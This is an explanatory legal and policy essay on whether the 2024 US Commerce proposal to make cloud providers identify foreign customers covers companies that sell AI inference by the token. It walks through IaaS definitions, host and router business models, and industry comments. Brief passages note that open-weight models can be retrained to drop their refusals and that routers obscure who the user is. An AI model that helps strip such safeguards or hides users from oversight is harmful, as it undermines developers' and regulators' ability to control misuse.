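# Do cloud know-your-customer rules reach customers who only buy AI inference?

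## Renting machines, buying tokens, and identifying customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and keep a record of who they are. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In the 2020s, the US government and some researchers set out to extend them to companies that rent out computing power over the internet, partly because customers use that power to build and run AI.

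A person with an email address and a means of payment can use a publicly downloadable AI model without downloading it. They open an account with a company that already runs the model, deposit a few dollars, copy an access key into a program and start sending questions. Each answer costs a fraction of a cent, and the person never rents, sets up or logs in to a server. Do identification rules for cloud computing reach that person, and should they?

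OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many other companies that run models. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* list three steps for getting started: create an account, buy credits, and generate a key. OpenRouter accepts major credit cards, the Chinese payment service AliPay, and USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. New users get a small free allowance, and some models are free for up to 50 requests a day, so a light user may not need a means of payment.

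### What the customer controls

Cloud companies sell computing in layers, and customers control less at each higher layer. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definitions of these layers.

The lowest layer is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets processing power, storage and network connections and can run any software on them, including an operating system. The provider controls the physical machines. A customer who rents a server with eight AI chips can train a model on it, run someone else's model or forecast the weather, and the provider doesn't need to know which.

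With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating system and storage. The customer uploads an application built with a programming language and tools the provider supports, and controls that application and perhaps some settings of its hosting environment. For example, a small firm might upload the code for its web shop and have the provider keep it running.

In software as a service (SaaS), the provider owns the application and runs it on its own machines, and the customer reaches it through a web browser or a program interface (an API, which lets one program send requests to another). Under Mell and Grance's definition, the customer controls nothing except, possibly, a few user-specific settings. The person with the access key seems to belong in this layer, since they pick a model from a list, write a prompt and perhaps cap the length of the answer. But NIST meant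 the definitions as a baseline for comparing cloud services, and whoever drafts a rule on AI can draw the line elsewhere.

The layers describe products, and one company often sells products in several layers. According to DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, as of 1 December 2026, the American cloud company charges for answers from models by the amount of text. It also rents chips by the hour to customers who want a model to themselves, at $4.41 for one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. For $5 a month, it stores a model the customer supplies, ready to run on those chips. A customer who does this has chosen the model but little of the software around it, so the product falls somewhere between the layers. Whether a company is an infrastructure provider can therefore depend on which product the customer buys.

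### Training, inference and the price of a token

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Training is expensive, and developers do it only occasionally. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year.

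Inference is the use of the finished model. The machine computes an answer to a prompt without changing the weights. Each answer takes very little computing, but the number of answers has no limit. Most AI regulation still rests on an older picture, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Beyond Training* as a few large laboratories running a few very long computations. Inference does not fit that picture, and it matters more than it used to because a model can gain ability at this stage by producing many attempts at a problem or by reasoning for longer. Ansari notes that this sometimes takes about as much computing as a small training run. Training and inference can run on the same chips, and Egan and Heim concede that a cloud provider cannot always tell which of the two a customer is doing, although how the chips are networked and the hours of use give some indication.

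Companies that sell inference usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. DigitalOcean estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words. It charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At those prices, a thousand questions of 750 words each, with answers half as long, cost 28 cents. The $4.41 it costs to rent an H100 for an hour would buy nearly 16 million output tokens, or about 12 million words. DigitalOcean takes payment in advance and suspends access when the balance runs out, so it carries little credit risk and has little need to identify customers to guard against it.

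### Open weights, hosts and routers

DigitalOcean can sell DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek has released the weights. Such models are often called "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" for most of them, because their developers publish the weights without all of the data and code behind them. The report describes a range of access, from models kept entirely in-house to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Between these, developers let customers send requests through an API, as Anthropic does with its Claude models, or adjust the model to their own needs.

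The condition "their own computers" is hard to meet for a large model. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 has 284 billion parameters, which take up 284 gigabytes at one byte each, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go to an inference host, a company that runs models on chips it owns or rents and sells access per token. DeepSeek released this model under the permissive MIT licence, so a host can sell access to it without a special agreement with DeepSeek. Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at the same price as DigitalOcean, and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at $0.09 and $0.18, about a third less.

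Differences between hosts can be much larger than this. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent test questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models. For the same model, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and response times by a factor of up to 68. Higher prices reliably came with faster responses, but not with greater accuracy. Over the first 13 days, the cheapest host that was good enough changed in 4 of the 17 combinations of model and task that the researchers could compare. Hosts may also alter the models they advertise, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) cites earlier research on how to detect compression, fine-tuning and other modifications. A customer on a budget therefore has reason to keep switching hosts.

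Model routers switch between hosts on the customer's behalf. A router holds one account for the customer and forwards each request to one of several hosts. OpenRouter charges the hosts' own prices and earns a fee when customers buy credits. If one host returns an error, it automatically tries the next. OpenRouter (2026) reported in August that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies, with a staff of 90. The payments company Stripe agreed that month to buy it for over $7 billion, according to the headline of Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). A few months earlier, investors had reportedly valued the company at $1.3 billion.

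### Who is in a position to know the user

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can update the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns, revoke a customer's access or shut the model down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). It loses this control once it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that attackers could then retrain the model to drop its refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access.

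How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes as an experiment and concluded that it still stayed below the company's "High" capability level for biological, chemical and cyber risks. Open-weight models have improved a good deal since then. Together AI reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 90.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed model in its comparison. A single test on which every model scores above 90% doesn't measure how far apart they are on long, difficult work. Still, DeepSeek V4 Flash is a strong model that costs 28 cents per million tokens, and its developer has no say over who buys those tokens.

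That leaves the host. The developer does not see the request, and the company that rents the host its chips sees a busy server. Only the host has an account, a payment and a stream of prompts in front of it. (A person who runs the model on their own hardware deals with no host at all, and an identification duty on hosts would miss them entirely.)

Routers make customers harder to identify. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, when a host requires some identity for the user, OpenRouter sends a hashed one, a scrambled code that stays the same across requests but does not reveal the user's name. The host can use the code to block an abusive user, and it can report an abusive account to OpenRouter, but it cannot tell who the user is. OpenRouter may not know either. Many of its customers are businesses with apps, and OpenRouter sees the apps' users as labels the app maker chooses, or does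 not see them at all. By default, OpenRouter logs each request's time, model and number of tokens, but not its text. The app maker may know the user, the router knows the app maker, and the host, whose machines produce the answer, knows the router.

### What banks do, and why governments want it for computing

KYC in American banking has four main parts, and the federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) covers most of them. A bank must have a written customer identification program (CIP). Under it, the bank must first obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth, before opening an account. A foreigner can give a passport number as the identification number.

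The bank must then verify the details it has collected within a reasonable time after the account opens. It may check a person's passport or driver's licence or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the details with a credit agency's files or a public database. The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, a standard well short of certainty. It must also check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists and decide in advance when failed verification will lead it to refuse or close an account. One regulated institution may rely on another's checks if the other certifies every year that it is carrying them out.

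The third part is record-keeping. The bank keeps the customer's identifying details until five years after the account closes, and its notes on how it verified them for five years after making them. The fourth part is reporting, which gives the bank a reason to use the information gathered under the first three. A neighbouring section in eCFR requires banks to monitor accounts on a continuing basis, report suspicious transactions, and keep information on the people who ultimately own or control corporate customers (their "beneficial owners").

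Congress imposed reporting duties on banks through the Bank Secrecy Act, which took effect in the early 1970s. The customer identification program came later. It implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law, according to the *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* from FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces these duties. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes common standards and names the countries that fall short of them.

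Egan and Heim made one of the fuller cases for extending all this to computing. When they wrote in October 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI chips. The United States restricted exports of those chips to China, but a Chinese customer could still use them over the internet. Egan and Heim thought banning such access would be a mistake and saw it as an opportunity for oversight. A cloud company already meters use for billing and can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. They wanted providers to identify customers and their beneficial owners, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Governments also have reason to identify customers because criminals and spies can launch computer attacks from rented machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed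 a rule that would require American IaaS providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain training of AI models, according to a summary the law firm DWT wrote at the time.

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training, to apply only above a threshold of computing power that a handful of developers could reach, and excluded inference from their paper. Ansari thinks the same kind of duty could in principle apply to inference, but that nobody has worked out how. A company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer with a long contract. Inference involves large numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes developers increasingly using models as components of larger automated systems. OpenRouter's own figures imply an average of roughly a million tokens a day for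 each of its 10 million developers and companies, which would cost between 14 and 28 cents at DigitalOcean's price for the DeepSeek model.

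## What the 2024 Commerce proposal required and what became of it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, set out the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined two different duties for American IaaS providers, identifying foreign customers and reporting foreign AI training.

The proposal's two duties came from different presidents. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to deal with foreign hackers. They were renting American servers, stealing data or spying from them, and moving to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers, which left investigators with little to obtain by court order. The order required Commerce to propose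 rules under which providers would verify the identity of foreign customers. This duty would apply whether or not the customer uses AI, so it would cover a Lisbon bakery that rents a small server for its website as well as a Lisbon laboratory that rents a thousand AI chips.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on 30 October 2023. One section directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person does business with an American provider to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. It also extended the identification duty to foreign resellers of American computing. The identification part of the proposal is therefore based mostly on the 2021 order, except for the provisions on foreign resellers, which are based on the 2023 order.

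A customer who buys only tokens does not train a model, so only the proposal's customer identification requirements could apply to them. Those requirements could apply only if selling tokens counts as infrastructure as a service.

Commerce issued its proposal three years after the first order. In September 2021 it asked the public how to carry out Order 13984 and received 21 comments. Commenters reported that providers had no common practice but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment before opening an account. Most expected substantial costs. Some thought the effort would fail because capable attackers know how to get around identity checks. Others asked Commerce to let each provider fit its checks to its own risks, and BIS largely adopted this suggestion.

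### Identifying the customer

Every American IaaS provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program scaled to its size, products and risks. The requirement would cover free trials. American resellers would count as providers too, though they could adopt the program of the company they buy from. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies would not count as providers.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

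- the customer's full legal name, or every name a business trades under
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the product
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each visit
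- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law it is organised under and the names of its beneficial owners

Unlike a bank, a provider would not have to ask for an identification number or a date of birth. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. A provider would, however, have to keep a log of IP addresses and update it for as long as the customer used the account, and the list of what banks must collect includes nothing similar. BIS believed that many providers already collected most of this information.

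Next, the provider would have to verify what a foreign customer had told it. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Banks follow the same standard, but the proposal's timing is stricter because it calls for verification before the account opens. The proposal is not quite consistent on this point, since it would also have providers set terms on which a customer may use an account while checks continue, and BIS asked for comments on whether to allow such early access at all. The provider's program would also have to cover when to refuse or close an account after verification fails, when to watch it more closely, and how to help a genuine customer who fails the check.

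The proposal did not specify how much checking is enough. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that it gave insufficient standards for a compliant "risk-based" program. The complaint seems fair, because a provider could not tell from the text whether a working payment card and email address would suffice, and BIS was still asking whether to require those two checks of everyone. Providers' checks might therefore range from passport scans at cautious companies to very little at careless ones.

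An attacker can hide behind a company, so the proposal would have providers identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise "substantial control" over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. Providers would collect the same information about these owners and verify the identities of the foreign ones. A firm with five equal partners has no owner at the 25 percent level. The control test would probably still cover whoever runs the firm, although BIS left the meaning of "substantial control" open for comment. Providers would have to make customers report new beneficial owners and periodically recheck the information they hold.

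The proposed rule would exempt only accounts whose customer and beneficial owners are all US persons, so it could cover an American company with a foreign owner. For example, a start-up registered in Delaware would be in scope if a Canadian living in Toronto owned a third of it.

The provider would keep the customer's identifying details, a copy or description of any document it relied on, and notes on how it had resolved discrepancies. It would keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, compared with five years for banks. It would have to protect them, for example with encryption, and restrict access to employees who need them. The records would stay with the provider, mainly so that investigators could obtain them through a lawful request, and the proposal doesn't call for a government register of cloud customers.

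Each provider would instead send Commerce a yearly certification about its program. The certification would describe the provider's verification methods and its tools for detecting malicious activity, give its number of customers, and list its foreign resellers. The provider would also have to account for every foreign customer it had failed to verify, including the date it would cut off the account. A new provider would have to file its first certification before opening an account for any foreign customer. Commerce could demand a copy of the program within ten days, do its own assessments, and request an audit. It expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

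An American provider would also have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran an equivalent program, and send Commerce an annual certification for each. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

### Why Americans would have to answer too

Order 13984 concerns foreign customers, so the rest of the proposed rule would not apply to an account once the provider had established that everyone behind it was a US person. A foreign attacker would lie if asked only to tick a box, so the proposed rule requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person.

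The definition of a US person complicates this. It includes citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they are, entities organised under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Japanese student in Boston is therefore a US person, but becomes a foreign person when he flies home for the summer. An American in Tokyo is still a US person. Neither a passport nor an IP address is enough on its own to establish a customer's status, and a customer can easily make an IP address look American by routing traffic through a server in the United States.

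The proposal's preamble and draft regulation differ on how much a provider would have to ask of Americans. Under the preamble, the provider would have to collect the minimum data from all prospective customers but would not have to verify the identity of Americans. Under the draft regulation, the fixed list of data applies only to foreign customers, and the provider may decide what information it needs to tell them apart from Americans. An account would then be exempt from the remaining rules if the provider "verifies", by the same methods it uses for foreigners, that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons.

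On either reading, providers would have to ask every new customer some questions, and existing customers too, since the preamble extends data collection to them. A company with millions of accounts would probably find it simpler and legally safer to put everyone through one procedure. Commenters in 2021 had generally supported verifying all prospective customers. BIS seems to have expected providers to accumulate a lot of information about Americans, because it asked whether it should require them to delete the data securely once they had determined that only US persons owned and could use an account.

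### Exemptions, restrictions and penalties

A provider could avoid the identification program by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it had a good enough program against abuse, which the proposal calls an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would list "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity, or complaints from victims and the police. It would then have to detect and respond to these, perhaps by contacting the customer, allowing only trusted payment methods, or suspending the account. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to keep it up to date.

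The Secretary would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time. It would count in a provider's favour if it voluntarily helped law enforcement investigations or belonged to a consortium in which providers pool data on abuse while protecting privacy. Exempt providers would still have to report foreign AI training.

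In effect, a provider could choose to monitor what accounts do instead of verifying who owns them. This might well work better against attackers who use stolen identities, since they can pass a check at sign-up but reveal themselves by their later behaviour. Some commenters in 2021 nonetheless opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Large companies that already employ abuse teams would probably find the exemption easiest to get, although the consortium was supposed to provide smaller ones with tools and expertise. The Secretary could also exempt a "specific type of Account", which might allow Commerce to exclude a whole class of low-risk products.

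The proposal would also let the Secretary restrict customers through two "special measures". Under the first, the Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for people located in a particular foreign country, if a significant number of people there were using American IaaS products for cyberattacks or reselling them to attackers. The second would allow the same restrictions on a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business abroad. These powers depend on the identification duty, because a provider cannot refuse customers in a given country without knowing where its customers are.

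The proposal is inconsistent about when special measures take effect. Under the preamble, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the draft regulation, the Secretary imposes the measure immediately on issuing the determination, but providers need not act on it for 180 days. The measure then lapses 365 days after it is imposed unless the Secretary extends it. Without an extension, it would bind providers for only about six months, and its target would already have had six months to move elsewhere, although BIS's main complaint about these attackers was how quickly they move.

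Penalties would follow the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. A provider could therefore in theory owe $250,000 over an account that brings in $5 a month. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. It would be a violation to fail to set up a program, fail to file a certification, or continue to deal with a foreign reseller that has no program.

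### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from a collection of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

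On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148. He did not revoke Order 13984, which he had issued himself. The best recent evidence for this is the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice of 24 March 2026. It extends the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama first declared in April 2015, and lists the orders that later presidents issued under it. The notice twice records that Order 14148 revoked Order 14110. It also lists Order 13984 but mentions no revocation, which the drafter is unlikely to have overlooked. President Biden had treated Order 13984 as part of the same framework in January 2025, in the message to Congress that accompanied the White House's *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to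 Deal with the National Emergency* (2025).

It is harder to establish whether Commerce still intends to finish the rule. US agencies regularly publish a list of the rules they are working on, the Unified Agenda, which identifies this one as RIN 0694-AJ35. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the BIS rules that the spring 2025 agenda placed at the proposed, final or completed stage, and this rule is not among them. A similar-looking entry, on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", belongs to a separate series about technology that foreign adversaries supply to Americans. The article's list leaves out long-term actions, on which an agency expects to do nothing for at least a year.

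Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of a later agenda, does include long-term actions and completed and withdrawn rules. The proposal appears under none of these headings. But the law firm selected rules that affect international trade and may not have thought this one qualified.

The three most important BIS rules in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 concern exports of AI technology, copper tariffs and drones. The statement also describes the regulations that BIS administers, none of which requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

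This evidence does not establish whether Commerce still lists the rule (RIN 0694-AJ35) as a long-term action or has dropped it from the agenda. The difference matters little to a provider, because a proposed rule is not binding and there is no public sign that Commerce is working on this one.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an export-control rule about advanced chips that requires data centres to examine their customers. The rule neither completes nor withdraws the 2024 proposal. It has a different Regulation Identifier Number (RIN) and amends different parts of the federal regulations than the proposal would have.

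### What authority is left

The proposed duty to report AI training was based on Order 14110, which is no longer in force. IEEPA gives its emergency powers to the president, and Commerce can use them only as far as a president has delegated them. Order 14110 did that for training reports, but Order 13984 contains no such instruction. The preamble to the draft regulation attributes the duty to Order 14110 throughout, although the regulation's list of legal authorities omits that order, which leaves room to argue that the duty never depended on it. The list cites IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, Order 13984 and an older order on technology supply chains. Commerce would probably need a new executive order or an act of Congress to revive the duty.

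The duty to make foreign resellers identify their customers has a weaker legal basis than the rest of the proposal's identification rules, because BIS took it from Order 14110. Commerce could try to rebuild the duty on Order 13984, which refers to verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". Without the duty, an attacker could again rent American servers through a foreign reseller that doesn't check who its customers are, which was one of the problems BIS set out to solve.

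Commerce still has authority for the rest of the identification half, including the exemptions and special measures. That authority lasts as long as the president renews the emergency each year, and the current renewal runs to 1 April 2027. But Order 13984 does not seem to require Commerce to finalize the rule. As BIS describes it, the order required the Secretary to propose regulations, which the Secretary did in January 2024. To finalize the rule, Commerce would have to remove the provisions on AI training, some of which are in the identification rules. For instance, providers would have to state in their annual certification what tools they use to detect a training run. Commerce might also have to invite comments again, since the last ones date from April 2024, when far fewer companies sold AI models by the token.

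## Whether selling tokens counts as infrastructure as a service

On the most natural reading of the 2024 proposal, a company that sells only tokens is not an IaaS provider and would not have to identify its customers. BIS left some doubt because its list of covered services includes several that do not seem to fit its own definition, and it asked the public which other products belong on the list.

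### The definition, element by element

Section 7.301 of the draft regulation defines infrastructure as a service. BIS took the definition from Order 13984, whose wording is close to NIST's definition of the lowest layer of cloud computing. The draft doesn't define the two higher layers.

One requirement for an IaaS product is that it be a product or service "offered to a consumer". The proposal does not define "consumer", but a "customer" can be any individual or entity, so the word presumably includes businesses. A host that sells tokens meets this requirement, and so does a router that gives some away, since free offerings count.

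The product must also provide processing, storage, networks or "other fundamental computing resources". A host runs the customer's prompt through its chips, which is processing in the ordinary sense. But if that were enough, this element would exclude almost nothing online, since even a website that converts dollars into euros processes what its visitors type. In the preamble, BIS says that a company that registers a domain name for a customer provides no such resource, while a company that looks up the numerical address behind a domain name does. Answering a prompt takes far more computing than looking up an address, so BIS would probably accept that a host provides processing.

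Finally, the consumer must be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined", such as operating systems and applications. Token sellers seem to fall outside the definition here, because the host chooses the models, the program that runs them and the operating system. The customer can only pick a model from the list, send text and get text back. Because the requirement is about ability, someone who rents a server and uses only the programs that came with it is still an IaaS customer, since they could install others.

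A prompt fits better among a model's inputs than under "software", since the draft regulation describes an AI model as something that produces outputs from "a given set of inputs". But the proposal defines neither "software" nor "predefined", so one could argue that a prompt is a program in plain English. It can run to thousands of words, with steps and conditions, and no host writes it in advance. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) cites a NIST definition of software that includes the data associated with a program, which would help this argument. However, the same argument would make a spreadsheet formula or a search query software too.

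The definition also says that the consumer "typically" controls the operating systems, storage and any deployed applications, though not most of the hardware. A token customer controls none of these. The word "typically" makes this a description rather than a strict condition, but the description still shows what kind of product the drafters had in mind. The definition also includes "managed" products, virtual machines, and physical machines that a provider dedicates to one person.

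### Seven AI products

One company may sell several AI products, and each must be assessed separately. The assessments in the table are based on the text of the definition. BIS itself names only the first product.

| Product | What the customer can run | Is it an IaaS product? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented virtual machine | Any program, including an operating system | Yes. The definition mentions virtual private servers. |
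| Serverless GPU job (the provider runs the customer's code on an AI chip and bills for the time) | The customer's own code | Probably. The provider controls the operating system but has not defined the code. |
| Dedicated endpoint for weights the customer uploads | A model of the customer's choice, inside the provider's serving program | Unclear. It depends on whether weights are software. If the customer can upload code as well, probably yes. |
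| Fine-tuning service | The provider's training program, on the customer's examples | Probably not, if the customer supplies only data and settings. |
| Per-token access to a listed open-weight model | Nothing of their own | No. The host has chosen all of the software. |
| Chat app | Nothing of their own | No. This is ordinary software as a service. |
| Model with a code-running sandbox | Programs that the model writes or the customer supplies | Probably, as far as the sandbox is concerned. |

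Uploaded weights are the hardest case. A file of weights looks like data because it does nothing until another program loads it, but the weights determine almost everything the model does. The draft regulation defines a model weight as a numerical parameter and doesn't say whether a file of them is software. If one customer buys tokens from a host's listed copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash and another uploads the same weights to a dedicated endpoint, they get the same answers, but only the second might have to prove who they are. This distinction makes some sense because the second customer could instead have uploaded a version retrained to drop its refusals.

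Fine-tuning raises a similar problem at a later stage. The customer puts in examples and gets out a model that did not exist before, which they then run, often on the same company's machines. If weights are software, the tuned model is arguably software that nobody predefined. (Whether fine-tuning would trigger the proposal's training report is a separate question.)

A sandbox is an isolated space on the provider's servers where a model can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. If the customer can dictate or paste in the program, they seem able to run software that is not predefined. The definition sets no minimum for computing power or duration, so a sandbox would not be excluded for being small or disappearing after an hour. A chat app could therefore become an IaaS product when its maker adds a tool for running code. The provider could argue that the customer has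 not "deployed" anything, and BIS might well agree, but the definition is unclear on this point.

The proposal attaches its duties to IaaS accounts, meaning formal business relationships "established to provide IaaS products". An account that lets a customer both buy tokens and rent servers is arguably an IaaS account from the start. A cloud company that sells both might then have to identify foreign customers who buy only tokens, while a company that sells only tokens would not. Customers who wanted to stay anonymous would use the second company.

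### The case for a wider reading

An argument that the proposal covers token sellers would probably start with the word "managed". The definition includes managed products, in which the provider is responsible for "some aspects of system configuration or maintenance", and a host manages everything. The preamble is broader and, read literally, covers tokens, because it includes every offering in which the consumer pays a third party for access to hardware the consumer does not control.

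The preamble's examples support the same reading. BIS would include content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website close to its visitors; proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else; and domain name resolution, which looks up internet addresses. Customers of these services mostly choose settings. If a proxy service is infrastructure as a service, the requirement of software "that is not predefined" cannot be strict, and a service that lets customers direct a very large AI model seems to qualify at least as well.

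The proposal's purpose is also an argument for counting token sales. BIS called its definition "expansive" and wanted it to reach products that foreign attackers can use against Americans. Elsewhere in the proposal, it lists finding software vulnerabilities and automating scams (social engineering) among the AI capabilities that worry it, so it clearly thought AI could help such attackers.

These arguments are reasonable but probably not strong enough. The sentence on managed products describes types of IaaS product and does not remove the conditions in the sentence before it. Providers would have to obey the regulation, not its preamble, and the regulation should prevail where the two conflict. BIS also has limited freedom to broaden a definition it took from an executive order. Read literally, the preamble would also cover web-based email and online photo albums, whose users do not control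 the hardware either.

The proxy example may also apply less well to AI models. An attacker's traffic passes through a proxy, so an investigator who traces an attack reaches the proxy company and wants to know who its customer was. A model that helped write the malicious code leaves no such trail in the victim's records. There may be good reasons to identify whoever asked for the code, but they differ from the concern about disposable servers that prompted Order 13984.

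BIS's estimates suggest that it had a limited group of companies in mind. Its low estimate was 25 providers, and its high estimate started from roughly 1,800 telecommunications resellers. To calculate the paperwork burden, it assumed that 929 companies would certify their programs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the Census Bureau's category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting contains over 17,000 entities, and took the mismatch as proof that the definition was incoherent. The definition may be incoherent, but BIS probably would not have used an estimate as low as 25 if it had meant to cover everyone who sells software over the internet.

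### What industry and its lawyers said about scope

In 2021, before the rule was proposed, many commenters asked Commerce to interpret "provider" as broadly as possible, while others wanted the term to exclude companies that sell only platforms or software. BIS answered that the proposal "reflects the Department's consideration of all relevant comments". That reply does not show which side persuaded it.

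BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, read the proposal narrowly and approved of it. In its view, the definition appears to exclude platform as a service, software as a service and "serverless" products, because the customer uses a platform or program that the provider supplies. This reasoning fits the sale of tokens, but it is less convincing for serverless jobs, where the customer writes the code that runs on the provider's platform.

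BSA nevertheless wanted BIS to put the exclusion in writing. Its suggested text would exclude software that users reach by connecting to "cloud-based applications over the internet", and platforms whose main purpose is to let customers use the provider's integrated tools. That would almost certainly remove tokens and chat apps from the rule, and probably fine-tuning and sandboxes too. BSA argued that attackers pose little risk when they use predefined software. That argument is reasonable for payroll programs and video calls but weak for AI models, because a model that can find security holes is also predefined software.

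The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, made the most detailed argument about scope. It did not trust the text to limit which services BIS could regulate. It pointed out that a virtual private network, which encrypts a customer's traffic and lets them choose little more than a server location, might count as a "proxy service". Customers of a content delivery network choose which files it stores but cannot run programs on it. If being able to store and transmit code were enough, every email and messaging service would qualify.

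The Coalition had reason to worry. In 2022, the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, had argued for a very broad interpretation that, by the Coalition's account, would include domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. An interpretation that covers payment processors would easily cover inference hosts too.

The Coalition proposed limiting "software" to applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems, which might exclude a sandbox without an internet connection from the rule. It also proposed that software count as "not predefined" only if the customer has "complete control" over its contents and capabilities. Choosing from a menu of ready-made templates, scripts or program interfaces would not be enough. A list of 400 models is such a menu, so this second limit would exclude token sales. It might also exclude services that run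 uploaded weights, because the customer controls the model but not the program that runs it.

The Coalition also argued that the proposal exceeds the president's statutory authority. The proposal rests on IEEPA, which bars the president from regulating the cross-border flow of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. The Coalition argued that the proposal does so by making it more expensive to serve foreigners. It was referring to proxies and address look-ups, but the argument would be stronger against a rule on tokens, since what a host sends abroad is text. A court might answer that a rule about who may hold an account regulates the account, not the text.

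The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also complained that the proposal's definitions were broad and ambiguous, but its examples were the terms for large AI models, training and the transactions that providers would have to report, not the definition of an IaaS product.

Law firms gave their clients somewhat different impressions of the definition's scope. Wilson Sonsini (2024) thought the definition appeared relatively narrow and would exclude companies offering, say, cloud spreadsheets, which perform "predefined tasks". But the firm noted that proxies and address look-ups also perform predefined tasks, so BIS might take a wider view. The regulation refers to "software" rather than tasks, and the difference matters for AI inference. A general-purpose AI model runs on predefined software, but its tasks are whatever the customer types. Under a test based on tasks, selling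 tokens would look more like renting out a server than offering a spreadsheet.

In *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Morrison Foerster called the definition "intentionally expansive" and thought it could cover many storage, platform and computing services, provided customers can run software that is not predefined. Fenwick (2024) advised cloud companies to review the definition carefully and mentioned the same three examples from the preamble. None of these firms considered a customer who pays by the token.

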